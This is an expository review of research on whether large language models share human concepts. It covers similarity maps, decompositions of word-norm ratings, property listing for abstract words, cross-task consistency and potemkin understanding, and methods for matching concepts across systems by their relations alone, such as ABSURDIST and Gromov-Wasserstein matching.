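Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with a map of human judgements in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. The map came from an existing dataset, THINGS, for which 12,340 people online made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among 1,854 kinds of object. The researchers picked 128 of these objects, including lions and banjos, and asked each model about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?" A sample of the 341,376 possible triplets is enough because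 each object's position has to fit many answers at once.

They then built a 30-dimensional map for each model, and rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human one. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared distance remaining between the two maps) / (squared spread of the human map).

They compared choices rather than internal activations because there is no general way to tell which parts of different models carry this kind of knowledge. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu and colleagues did use internal vectors, with models that had to name a thing from its description.

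Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Some pairs from the full ranking show how much the effect varied.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

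Larger models also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.45 between parameter count and R². In a regression that included all the features, however, size had no further predictive value, while wider internal layers and a longer maximum input still predicted higher scores. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 0.438, close to the 0.460 of the version nearly seven times its size. Models trained on images as well as text did not score higher, and in the joint regression this training was associated with lower scores, though the sample included few such models. The models also differed in ways the researchers could not record, such as the make-up of their training text, so these associations do not establish what causes a human-like map.

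The effect of instruction tuning is hard to interpret. A base model may not treat the prompt as a question, in which case its map would reflect nearly random answers. Tuning might have left the similarity structure of Qwen2.5 7B much the same and only made the model able to report it. The scores correlated at 0.68 with a standard test of instruction-following, which fits this reading. Asking every question twice, as Marti and colleagues did with people, would help separate random answers from stable but unusual ones.

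The best model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, accounted for about half of the variation in the human map. Studdiford and colleagues did not report a human ceiling, the score that a second group of people would get, so we can't say how close the model came to it. GPT-5.4, a proprietary OpenAI model included as a reference point, scored lower than some of the open models, although it is far stronger on most benchmarks. The other reference point, FastText, is a much smaller system that stores one fixed vector for each word, and it scored notably high. A good part of the human map may therefore be recoverable just from which words tend to occur together.

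The overall score also hides differences between concepts. Models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. They did worse on words with several meanings, so a model that puts "bat" in an odd place may be averaging over the animal and the sports equipment.

### Separating concepts from habits of rating

A *word norm* is a table of people's average ratings of many words on one scale, such as how pleasant or how concrete each word is. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate 107,083 words on the scales of 14 published norms, which include emotional arousal, morality, humour and the five senses. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings.

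Two models can rate a word differently without understanding it differently. One may simply prefer high numbers, or may give a different number each time. Kriegmair and Wulff separated these possibilities by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + trait + bias + idiosyncrasy + noise.

*Trait* is how far a word's average across all the models is from the overall mean. *Bias* is how far a model's average across all the words is from the overall mean. *Idiosyncrasy* is what remains for a particular model and word after subtracting trait and bias, and *noise* is the variation between repeated ratings by the same model. Suppose two models rate three words for how exciting they are. These invented numbers are averages over many repetitions, so the noise has averaged out.

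| Word | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Idiosyncrasy of model 1 | Idiosyncrasy of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 7 | 7 | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| Pillow | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wedding | 4 | 8 | 6 | −1 | +1 |

The overall mean is 5, and model 2 rates words 2 points higher than model 1 on average, so model 2 has a bias of +1 and model 1 has a bias of −1. If the models differed only in bias, model 2 would rate a wedding 7 and model 1 would rate it 5. Their actual ratings are 8 and 4, and the extra point on each side is idiosyncrasy. The models also differ over the storm, although both rated it 7, because model 1's average rating is 4 and model 2's is 6, so model 1 rated the storm as more exciting relative to its usual ratings.

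Of these components, only idiosyncrasy counts as a difference in concepts. Trait is what the models agree on. Bias shifts every word's rating by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the words or the gaps between them. Noise makes a model differ from itself as much as from any other model. Averaged over the 14 norms, trait accounted for 32.1% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and noise together for the other 51.0%. Excluding bias and noise, the models shared about two-thirds of the variance, and about a third was particular to individual models.

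How much the models shared depended on the scale. Idiosyncrasy accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in ratings of how positive or negative a word is, but 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. Each model's idiosyncrasies were also related across norms. When Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's deviations on one norm from deviations on the other 13, the model's own deviations predicted them 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as other models' deviations did.

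The equation does not remove every general bias in how a model rates words. A model that favours the ends of the scale stretches its ratings, placing exciting words too high and calm words too low. This bias isn't specific to particular words, but the equation counts it as idiosyncrasy because the deviation differs from word to word. Stretching could inflate the 16.9%, but it probably explains little of the pattern across norms, since one stretched model's deviations should predict another's about as well as its own.

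A real difference between models over a word also need not be a difference in concepts. A model that rates weddings as especially exciting might have the same concept of a wedding as the others but different associations with it, which is Shea's distinction between concept and conception. A researcher who thinks that all of a concept's associations make it the concept it is will count all the genuine idiosyncrasy as conceptual difference, while an externalist may count none of it.

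A stable response to a word may also depend on something other than the feature the researcher has in mind. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) asked seven language models to hint at a hidden pair of objects by picking one description from a short fixed list, such as "about the size of a football". He scored each model under three rules, giving 21 results. In all 21, the model's choice depended reliably on the objects. Yet in 8 of them, the measure of whether the model preferred the best-fitting description or the most distinguishing one was no different from random choice. Huynh has not yet collected human answers for comparison, but his point about method also applies to word ratings. Five consistent ratings of "wedding" for excitement do not show that the model is rating excitement.

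Kriegmair and Wulff also correlated each model's average ratings with the published human norms. The mean correlation over the 14 norms ranged from 0.48 for the least human-like model to 0.67 for the most. Bias can't explain why these correlations fall below 1, because adding the same amount to every rating does not change a correlation. Kriegmair and Wulff suggest that the models represent meaning partly in their own way, rather than as a noisy copy of how we do. That may be right, but the human norms contain noise too, so even a model that rated words just as a person does would not correlate perfectly with them.

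### Abstract concepts

A rating scale specifies which aspect of a word the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) wanted to know what models mention when the question doesn't specify one. They were interested in abstract concepts such as justice, which people seem to understand partly through feelings, social situations and things they have seen. They repeated two property-listing experiments from psychology with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

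In the first experiment, each model gave four associations, situations or properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. The prompt gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories (things we sense or do, inner states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations), which gave each word a profile, such as 50% verbal association and 25% emotion. For each category, the researchers correlated the models' profiles with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. In the second experiment, the models wrote five clues that would let a partner guess each of 236 other abstract words, and the researchers used a different set of categories.

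| | Best model | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, abstract words | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Second experiment, abstract words | 0.33 or 0.36 | 0.91 |

The paper gives two figures for the best model in the second experiment, 0.33 in its main text and 0.36 in its full results. Model size did not help. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters came second in the first experiment, while the largest Gemma 3 model came last. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. On the second experiment's 119 concrete words, the models reached between 0.29 and 0.53, so the gap was smaller there but remained.

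Chlapanis and colleagues also correlated the models' profiles with one another. On abstract words, models from different companies resembled each other considerably more than any of them resembled people. On concrete words, the correlations between models were in a similar range to those between models and people. This is some of the best behavioural evidence that models share concepts with each other, and it fits the large shared component that Kriegmair and Wulff found. The models learned from overlapping text by similar methods, so they probably have something in common that people lack.

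The way the answers were sorted may have affected this finding. In the first experiment, people had sorted the human answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sorted the answers of every model. If it tends to classify certain kinds of answer as verbal association, that tendency will affect all the models' profiles and make them look more alike. Chlapanis and colleagues recoded three models' answers by hand, and the correlation with people changed by only 0.014 on average. The coder is therefore unlikely to have created the gap between models and humans, but the recoding doesn't test whether using the same coder for every model exaggerates their resemblance to each other.

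The profiles are also coarse. If a person lists "gavel" and "courtroom" for "justice" and a model lists "scales" and "blindfold", they get the same profile, because all four are things we can see. A low correlation therefore shows that a model lists different kinds of property than people do, but a model could correlate highly with people and still list different properties.

The same 21 models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, for example by how far they agreed with "I relate this word with human emotion". The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a mean correlation of 0.76 with people. The paper gives the human ceiling as about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the model was either somewhat below the ceiling or almost at it. Larger models did better, mainly on the sensory scales, where Gemma 3's correlation rose from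 −0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion. The models can evidently connect abstract words with emotion when a question names it, but mostly don't do so unprompted, so a researcher's verdict on whether they share our concept of justice could depend on the task.

### What a correlation can hide

How closely a model's word ratings match human ones can depend on the kind of correlation used. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González et al., 2025) compared eight models with human norms and found a weaker match on sensory scales than on scales such as concreteness. For taste and smell, the models scored considerably higher on the usual Pearson correlation than on the Spearman correlation. Few words have anything to do with taste, so most ratings are close to zero. The Pearson correlation gives most weight to the few high ratings, and a model can do well on it by telling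 foods from everything else. The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the words, so trivial differences between words that have almost nothing to do with taste count as much as larger ones.

Neither measure identifies the words on which people and models disagree. People rated "lemon" at 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o rated it at 4.49, but Gemma 2 9B rated it at 0.01. One such disagreement hardly affects a correlation over tens of thousands of words, but it is relevant to whether Gemma has our concept of a lemon.

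Averaging over people has a larger effect. The human ceiling of 0.91 in the second property-listing experiment is the correlation between two panels of about 30 people, and most of the differences between individuals cancel out in a panel's average. We can work backwards to individuals with the Spearman–Brown formula, which Chlapanis and colleagues also used. If two people correlate at r, two panels of N people correlate at

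N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r).

With N = 30, a panel correlation of 0.91 means that r is only about 0.25. One person would correlate with the average of a panel at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. The best model's 0.36 is also below this, but much closer to it than to 0.91. The comparison still slightly favours the model, because its answers are averaged over ten runs and the person's are not. Averaging one person's answers over ten repetitions would probably raise her correlation above 0.48.

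The ceiling therefore tests whether a model resembles the average of a group, and no individual has to resemble that average closely. A model could exactly match one of the groups that Marti and colleagues found among people and still correlate poorly with the average across all the people. It could also match the average closely and have a similarity structure that no person has. To find out whether models fall outside the human range, researchers would have to compare each model with individual people. The triplet map and the published norms don't allow this because both pool everyone's answers.

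Psychologists have published word norms online for years, and Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, warn that models may have trained on the data that researchers use to evaluate them. A model that has memorised the published concreteness rating of "bicycle" will agree with people whatever its concept of a bicycle. If several models have memorised it, they will also agree with each other. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model trained on these norms, because the developers of most models do not release the training text.

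Memory of published ratings is unlikely to explain all the agreement between models. Kriegmair and Wulff's models rated 107,083 words for morality, but the published norm behind that scale covers only about 750. Memory could more easily inflate the correlations with people, because the researchers could compute them only for words with published ratings. Remembering norms would raise a model's scores, so it can't explain low scores such as those in the property-listing experiments.

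The wording of a question can create differences as well as agreement. Conde, Grandury and colleagues advise researchers to ask about each word in a separate query, because a model's rating can depend on the words that came before it in a list. They suggest presenting the list in two orders and treating a correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings as a sign that order matters. Studies of models rarely vary the instructions as carefully. In the two property-listing experiments, Llama 3.1 70B ranked first under one set of instructions and eleventh under the other, though the words and categories had also changed. Both experiments found a gap between models and people, so one badly chosen prompt probably did not cause it.

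Kriegmair and Wulff used one prompt for each scale and repeated it five times, which does not show how the ratings would change with different wording. If a model's reaction to a word depends on the prompt's wording, their analysis counts that reaction as idiosyncrasy. This may matter for their arousal scale. Following the original study, the prompt put "excited" at 1 and "calm" at 9, and the researchers reversed the ratings afterwards. A model that overlooked the unusual direction would have rated a storm at 8 and a pillow at 2, which would become 2 and 8 after the reversal. These ratings would count as large differences over particular words in the equation, even if the model judged storms to be exactly as exciting as the other models did.

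## Whether different tests of the same concept agree

A model that misreads an unusual rating scale can look as if it has an unusual concept. A researcher who suspects this can test the same concept in another way. If a system's answers all depend on one concept, then rating pairs of things, choosing the more similar of two things and listing features should all reveal roughly the same concept. If the results disagree, either some of the tests are misleading or the system has no single concept for them to reveal.

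### Thirty objects and three tasks

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, checked this assumption for people and for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They chose 15 tools, such as an axe and an anvil, and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as a cobra and a toad. They then estimated the similarity structure of the 30 items in three ways:

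- Belgian students had listed features of each item in Dutch for an older study, and four raters had checked which items had which features. Items that share many features count as similar.
- 18 people in the US made 3,600 triplet judgements in English.
- 10 people in the US rated all 435 pairs of items for similarity on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers gave GPT-3 versions of the same tasks. They made a map from each task, fitted the maps to one another and calculated the share of the variation in one map that another accounted for.

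| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and pair ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triplets and pair ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

The human maps agreed well even though the tasks differed in language, country and decade. GPT-3 answered everything in English, so its maps should have differed less.

However, most of the disagreement between GPT-3's test results came from its pair ratings. These accounted for only 51% of the variation in people's pair ratings, whereas the map from GPT-3's feature judgements accounted for 89%. Google's FLAN-T5 XXL gave pair ratings that failed to separate the tools from the reptiles. GPT-3 may have represented lizards and hammers consistently but been bad at rating them on a seven-point scale. Without the pair ratings, the only figure left for GPT-3 is the 0.72, which equals the lowest figure for people.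 The human maps also benefited from pooling many people's answers.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual "core" that stays much the same whatever the task, while a language model computes each word's vector partly from the surrounding text, so a new question may produce a new structure. When they had some models reason in writing before answering, the models came closer to people, but only some became more consistent across tasks, and none became as consistent as people.

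No study seems to have repeated the three-task comparison with later models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 result as a basic difference between people and language models. Chlapanis and colleagues provided indirect evidence in 2026 when they found that 21 models resembled people much more when rating abstract words than when listing associations. But the two tasks used different words, and they compared the models with people instead of comparing each model's answers across tasks.

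### Keystone questions

Suresh and colleagues compared whole similarity structures. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. They begin by explaining why a short exam can test a person's understanding, even though a concept applies to far more cases than any exam could include. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, and a few good questions can rule these out.

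To make this precise, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each text in X the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it is not. Let f\* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of texts in X for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

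So a person who gets everything in S right must have the correct interpretation. Suppose people only ever understand a haiku as a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, as one with 5, 8 and 5, or as any three-line poem. Only a person with the correct interpretation will say that a three-line poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is not a haiku, so this one poem is a keystone set.

A model might have an interpretation that no person has. Suppose it accepts poems with 5, 7 and 5 syllables as haiku unless they mention a city. It will correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem, and so pass the test, but it will also reject a haiku about Paris. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, and the poem about Paris a *potemkin*. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as F_h. Strictly, it would be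 enough for models to have no misinterpretations that people lack.

The model's rule about cities resembles Kripke's "quus", which matches addition on every sum that someone has tried. A keystone set works for people because people happen not to follow such rules, so it is not a general answer to Kripke. Whether models follow such rules is a separate empirical question.

### Defining a concept and using it

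Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 from literature (such as the haiku), 9 from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, then gave the models three kinds of task. In *classification*, a model had to say whether something was an instance of the concept. In *generation*, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as including a particular word. In *editing*, it had to change or complete something so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

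In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem about winter whose lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost". The missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "about" does, but GPT-4o wrote "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

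Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers. A careless person might write "soft", though, and notice the mistake only when reading the poem aloud. The word also suits a cat, the subject of that line, and sounds rather like "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o may have been responding to the nearby words rather than applying an odd rule about rhyme.

The table gives each model's error rate on concepts it had defined correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models judged examples they had written themselves.

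| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Misjudged own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6 |
| All models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 | 11 |

The first and last columns show half the published figures, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled those error rates so that 1 would represent guessing, which gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong. Their main table gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but their appendix gives 0.55, which matches the average of the seven models. Small differences between models mean little, because each model produced only one example per concept in the generation task, which leaves a standard error of about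 nine percentage points.

### Models that contradict themselves

A model could make these errors because it has a stable but wrong idea of a concept, or because its answers conflict. To distinguish these explanations, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own examples in a new conversation and asked whether they were instances of the concept. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases overall. The rate was lower for two models that reason at length before answering, at 1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

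A model can agree with itself and still be wrong. Gemini 2.0 made errors in 27% of its classifications but misjudged only 5% of its own examples. It may have had a stable concept that differed from the experts', or it may have written examples that were easy to judge. Disagreement is just as ambiguous, because a model that rejects its own bad example, as GPT-4o did with "soft", has applied the concept correctly the second time.

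The researchers also used a more general procedure. When a model answered a standard benchmark question correctly, it was asked to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers. It also graded versions into which it had deliberately put a subtle error. The models' grades were wrong by this standard in 31% of cases. The rate was 33% for o3-mini and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, although both had hardly ever misjudged their own examples earlier.

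Mancoridis and colleagues call 31% a lower bound on potemkins, since a model may also approve of its own mistakes, and those cases produce no disagreement. The figure is better described as a lower bound on mistakes of some kind, because an arithmetic error can make an answer or a grade wrong even when the model has the concept being tested.

### Whether the errors show a missing concept

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people. To answer the worry that their tasks were too hard, they give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. In one, a model correctly defined the sunk cost fallacy as continuing something only because of what one has already invested in it. When asked for a line that would show a writer committing the fallacy, it suggested "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this", which is closer to the opposite. But the researchers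 picked these examples to make their point, so the examples don't show how often a person would fail the other items.

In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic argues that the assumption about people is wrong too. Students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they have learned, and other people can give examples of a concept that they cannot formally define. The critic still expects people to do better than the models, and takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. That seems fair, though nobody has measured the gap on these items. (The post also halves all the error rates to undo the doubling, which makes the generation and editing rates look too low.)

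If a correct definition is weak evidence that a model understands a concept, a researcher can require more correct answers. Mancoridis and colleagues required up to four correct classifications as well as a correct definition, then checked whether the model could answer all ten further questions about the concept correctly. The average score rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with all four classifications. They call this gain modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that got each question right 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 20% of the time, and a model that got each right 91% of the time would do so about 39% of the time.

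Some of the tasks also required much more than understanding the concept. An outcome of a game is *Pareto optimal* if no player could do better without another doing worse. To show that it could use this concept, a model had to construct a game with three actions for each player and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Someone who understood the definition might still need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none of the ones about psychological biases.

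The models made the most classification errors on psychological biases, with error rates from 31% to 41%. They had to decide whether the writers of Reddit posts were, for example, catastrophising, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. Without a rough human baseline, such as how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two, these errors could as easily reflect real uncertainty about the posts as a faulty concept. The rhyme example is stronger evidence of a faulty concept, because it has a clear answer and GPT-4o could give it.

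### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 32-concept test on newer models, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the idea to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* added five tests of the same rule. A model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs followed it, create a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one.

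They tested five models on 400 public puzzles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of them in the usual way, but the five models passed all the added tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, depending on the model. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that independently passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. Stronger evidence of inconsistency is that the models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written it correctly as a program. Mancoridis and colleagues found something similar with definitions, in much weaker models.

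Repeating the tests also changed the results. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. So for about a fifth of the puzzles it passed in one run, it failed at least one test in the other. Because results vary this much when the same tests are repeated, disagreement between different tests is less informative.

The study has limits as evidence about concepts. A model has to work out a puzzle's rule from a few examples, whereas its training included thousands of texts containing the word "haiku". Several rules can also fit the same examples, so a model may apply a reasonable rule that the researchers did not intend. Most of the models had little time to reason, which probably lowered their scores. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. But people had tried these puzzles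 only in the usual form, so there is no human baseline for the added tests either.

### A pattern unlike any natural system's

In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, Timothy Rogers, who worked on the 2023 study, proposes giving AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists devised for infants, animals and patients. He thinks the pattern of success and failure that distinguishes current models from natural systems also reveals something about human concepts that earlier work mostly overlooked and that may be essential to having a concept at all. He doesn't specify what this is in the abstract, but agreement across tasks is a plausible candidate.

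A gap between drawing inferences with words and applying them would not be enough to support Rogers's claim, since brain injuries can also separate these abilities. He would need a particular combination that no person or animal shows. A system that defines terms fluently but misapplies them to easy cases might show such a combination, but we could confirm this only by comparing it with people on the same items.

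Even if he is right about the pattern, concluding that models lack concepts requires assuming that every concept must show itself as ours do. A safer conclusion is that tests designed for people may mislead us about models. A person who can explain something can usually also use it, predict it and spot mistakes about it, so we treat one ability as evidence of the rest. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this inference is unsafe for language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output.

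### Three readings of inconsistency

The simplest account of inconsistency, that an inconsistent model has no concept, fits the results poorly as a general explanation. On this account, a model can define a haiku because it has read many definitions, but it has nothing further to apply. The seven models classified 72.5% of the items correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, and some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended. The models also produced valid examples 60% of the time under extra conditions. Shortcuts could explain part of this success, and a model may well lack some of the 32 concepts.

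A model might instead have several concepts behind one word. GPT-4o could use one notion of rhyme when it explains poetry and another when it writes it. Queloz and Beckmann say that a model may represent what we would treat as one concept in several partly overlapping ways. If these representations lead to different judgements, and different tasks draw on different ones, each task would give stable results that conflict with those of the others. GPT-3's triplet judgements do look stable, since the map made from most of them predicted 78% of the rest. Finding out whether different internal states lie behind different tasks would require studying models' internal vectors, which can change with the format of a question.

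The remaining possibility is that the model has one concept but sometimes fails to use it. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, a sound mechanism can be present but drowned out by others. This fits the "soft" case, where GPT-4o had the knowledge it needed but still chose the wrong word. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes similar cases. The researchers introduced errors into definitions of technical terms and asked models whether to accept the definitions. Sometimes a model pointed out the error in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

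If access is the problem, time to reason should help, and it seems to have helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 recognise their own examples. But DeepSeek-R1 made more editing errors than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, and in the software study both reasoning models accepted 78 false definitions that at least one other model rejected. In one altered definition, a standby component takes over "when a failure occurs", with no requirement that the failure be in the primary component. A knowledgeable reader can fill in the missing words without noticing, and a reasoning model may do the same.

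Repeated testing can help to separate several concepts from one that a model uses unreliably. Suppose a researcher makes two similarity tables for a model, one from a feature task and one from a rating task, and they correlate at 0.50. She then repeats each task with reworded questions to see how well it agrees with itself. A standard formula estimates what the correlation between the tasks would be without the random variation within each:

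corrected correlation = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB),

where r_AB is the correlation between the two tasks, and r_AA and r_BB are the correlations of each task with its own repetition. If both tasks repeat at 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.83, and most of the disagreement was noise. This is what unreliable access to one concept would produce. If both repeat at 0.95, it is only 0.53, and the tasks really do give different pictures. The same check would be useful where a model's measured and stated probabilities disagree.

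A model could misuse a rating scale in the same way every time, so even a stable difference may not mean that it has two concepts. Researchers could also correct the model on one task and check whether its behaviour changes on another. For example, they could tell GPT-4o that near rhymes like "time" and "mine" count as rhymes, then check whether it accepts such pairs in other people's poems and uses them in its own. If only its judgements changed, that would be some evidence that it uses one concept to judge rhymes and another to write them, though it might instead have failed to follow the new rule while writing.

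For now, unreliable access to a concept is the best explanation for the rhyme example and the variation between GPT-5.4's two runs. The evidence that a model has several concepts rather than one is weaker, because the clearest disagreement between tasks came from GPT-3's pair ratings, and the rating scale may have caused it.

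## Matching concepts across systems by their relations alone

When researchers compare two similarity structures, they usually know in advance which items go together. To fit a model's map to the human one, Studdiford and colleagues had to know that "lion" on one map went with "lion" on the other, the kind of assumption Fodor and Lepore objected to. In a stricter test, a researcher removes the names from two tables of distances, shuffles the rows of one, and has an algorithm pair each concept with its counterpart. She uses the names only afterwards, to check the pairs. If most are correct, the concepts' relations to one another were enough to pick them out, without a shared word or a shared object to point at.

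### Early simulations

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) presents an algorithm of this kind, ABSURDIST, as a reply to Fodor. In the paper's example, Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores and John believes that they grow from seeds. Fodor would say that the two can share a concept of mushrooms only if it is literally the same concept. Goldstone and Rogosky think it is enough for their concepts to correspond, that is, to play equivalent roles in each person's conceptual system.

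ABSURDIST keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every possible pair, and all the scores start near 0.5. The support for pairing concept q in one system with concept x in the other is

R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) × C(r, y) / (n − 1).

The sum runs over every other concept r in the first system and y in the second. D is the distance between two concepts in the same system, C(r, y) is the current score for pairing r with y, and n is the size of the smaller system. If q is as far from r as x is from y, that supports pairing q with x, but only to the extent that C(r, y) is high. Rival pairs that include q or x lower the score for pairing q with x. The scores change together over thousands of steps, and most end up near 0 or 1.

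Goldstone and Rogosky tested the algorithm on random points in a plane and a copy in which they had moved each point slightly. With noise of 0.3%, it paired every point correctly less than half of the time for systems of three points, 74% of the time for five and 92% for fifteen. A larger system has more possible wrong pairings, but it also gives each point a more distinctive set of distances. With noise of 0.6%, the algorithm paired every point correctly in the fifteen-point systems only 17% of the time. That is still far better than chance, but Joan's and John's concept systems surely differ by more than 0.6%.

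Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, looked for the same effect in real data. They built one system from words that occur together in web text, a second from objects that appear together in photographs, and a third from sounds that occur together in recordings. They generated thousands of pairings with known numbers of errors and checked whether the more accurate ones also made the two similarity tables correlate better, rather than searching for the best pairing. For text and photographs, accuracy and fit correlated weakly with 10 concepts (0.16) but almost perfectly with 300 (0.98).

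The fit is much better at ruling out large errors than small ones. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, worsened it by 1.31% on average, but swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, worsened it by only 0.16%. In small systems, some wrong pairings fitted better than the correct one. People had labelled the objects in the photographs, so human categories were built into both systems. However, Roads and Love still found a fairly strong signal when they used image vectors computed from pixels.

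### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

The most common method for pairing concepts is *Gromov-Wasserstein matching*, which comes from a branch of mathematics called optimal transport. It searches for the pairing that makes the distances between concepts in one system as close as possible to the corresponding distances in the other.

Suppose a person's distances are 1 between robin and penguin, 2 between robin and bat, and 2.5 between penguin and bat. A model has three unnamed concepts, X, Y and Z, with distances of 1 between Y and Z, 2 between X and Z, and 2.5 between X and Y. There are six ways to pair the person's concepts with the model's. For each one, we square the three differences between corresponding distances and add up the squares.

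| Robin | Penguin | Bat | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | 0 |
| Y | Z | X | 0.5 |
| Z | X | Y | 2 |
| X | Z | Y | 3.5 |
| Y | X | Z | 3.5 |
| X | Y | Z | 4.5 |

The first pairing fits perfectly, so the distances alone identify Z as the robin. If all three distances were 2 in both systems, every pairing would have a mismatch of 0, and an algorithm could only pick one at random, with a one-in-six chance of getting all three right.

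Between these extremes, a small difference can make a wrong pairing fit clearly better than the correct one. Suppose the model's bat is 2.4 from its robin and 2.2 from its penguin, and nothing else changes. The correct pairing now has a mismatch of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, while exchanging the robin and the penguin gives 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, so the algorithm would choose the wrong pairing.

With 93 concepts there are about 10^144 pairings, too many to check one by one. The algorithm therefore works with partial matches. It fills a table Γ, in which Γ_ik is the weight on matching concept i with concept k, and adjusts the table to minimise

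Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl,

where D and D′ are the distances in the two systems and the sum runs over every i and j in the first and every k and l in the second. Small adjustments can lead to a table that no further small adjustment improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Researchers therefore start from many random tables and keep the result with the lowest total, which they can identify without knowing the names.

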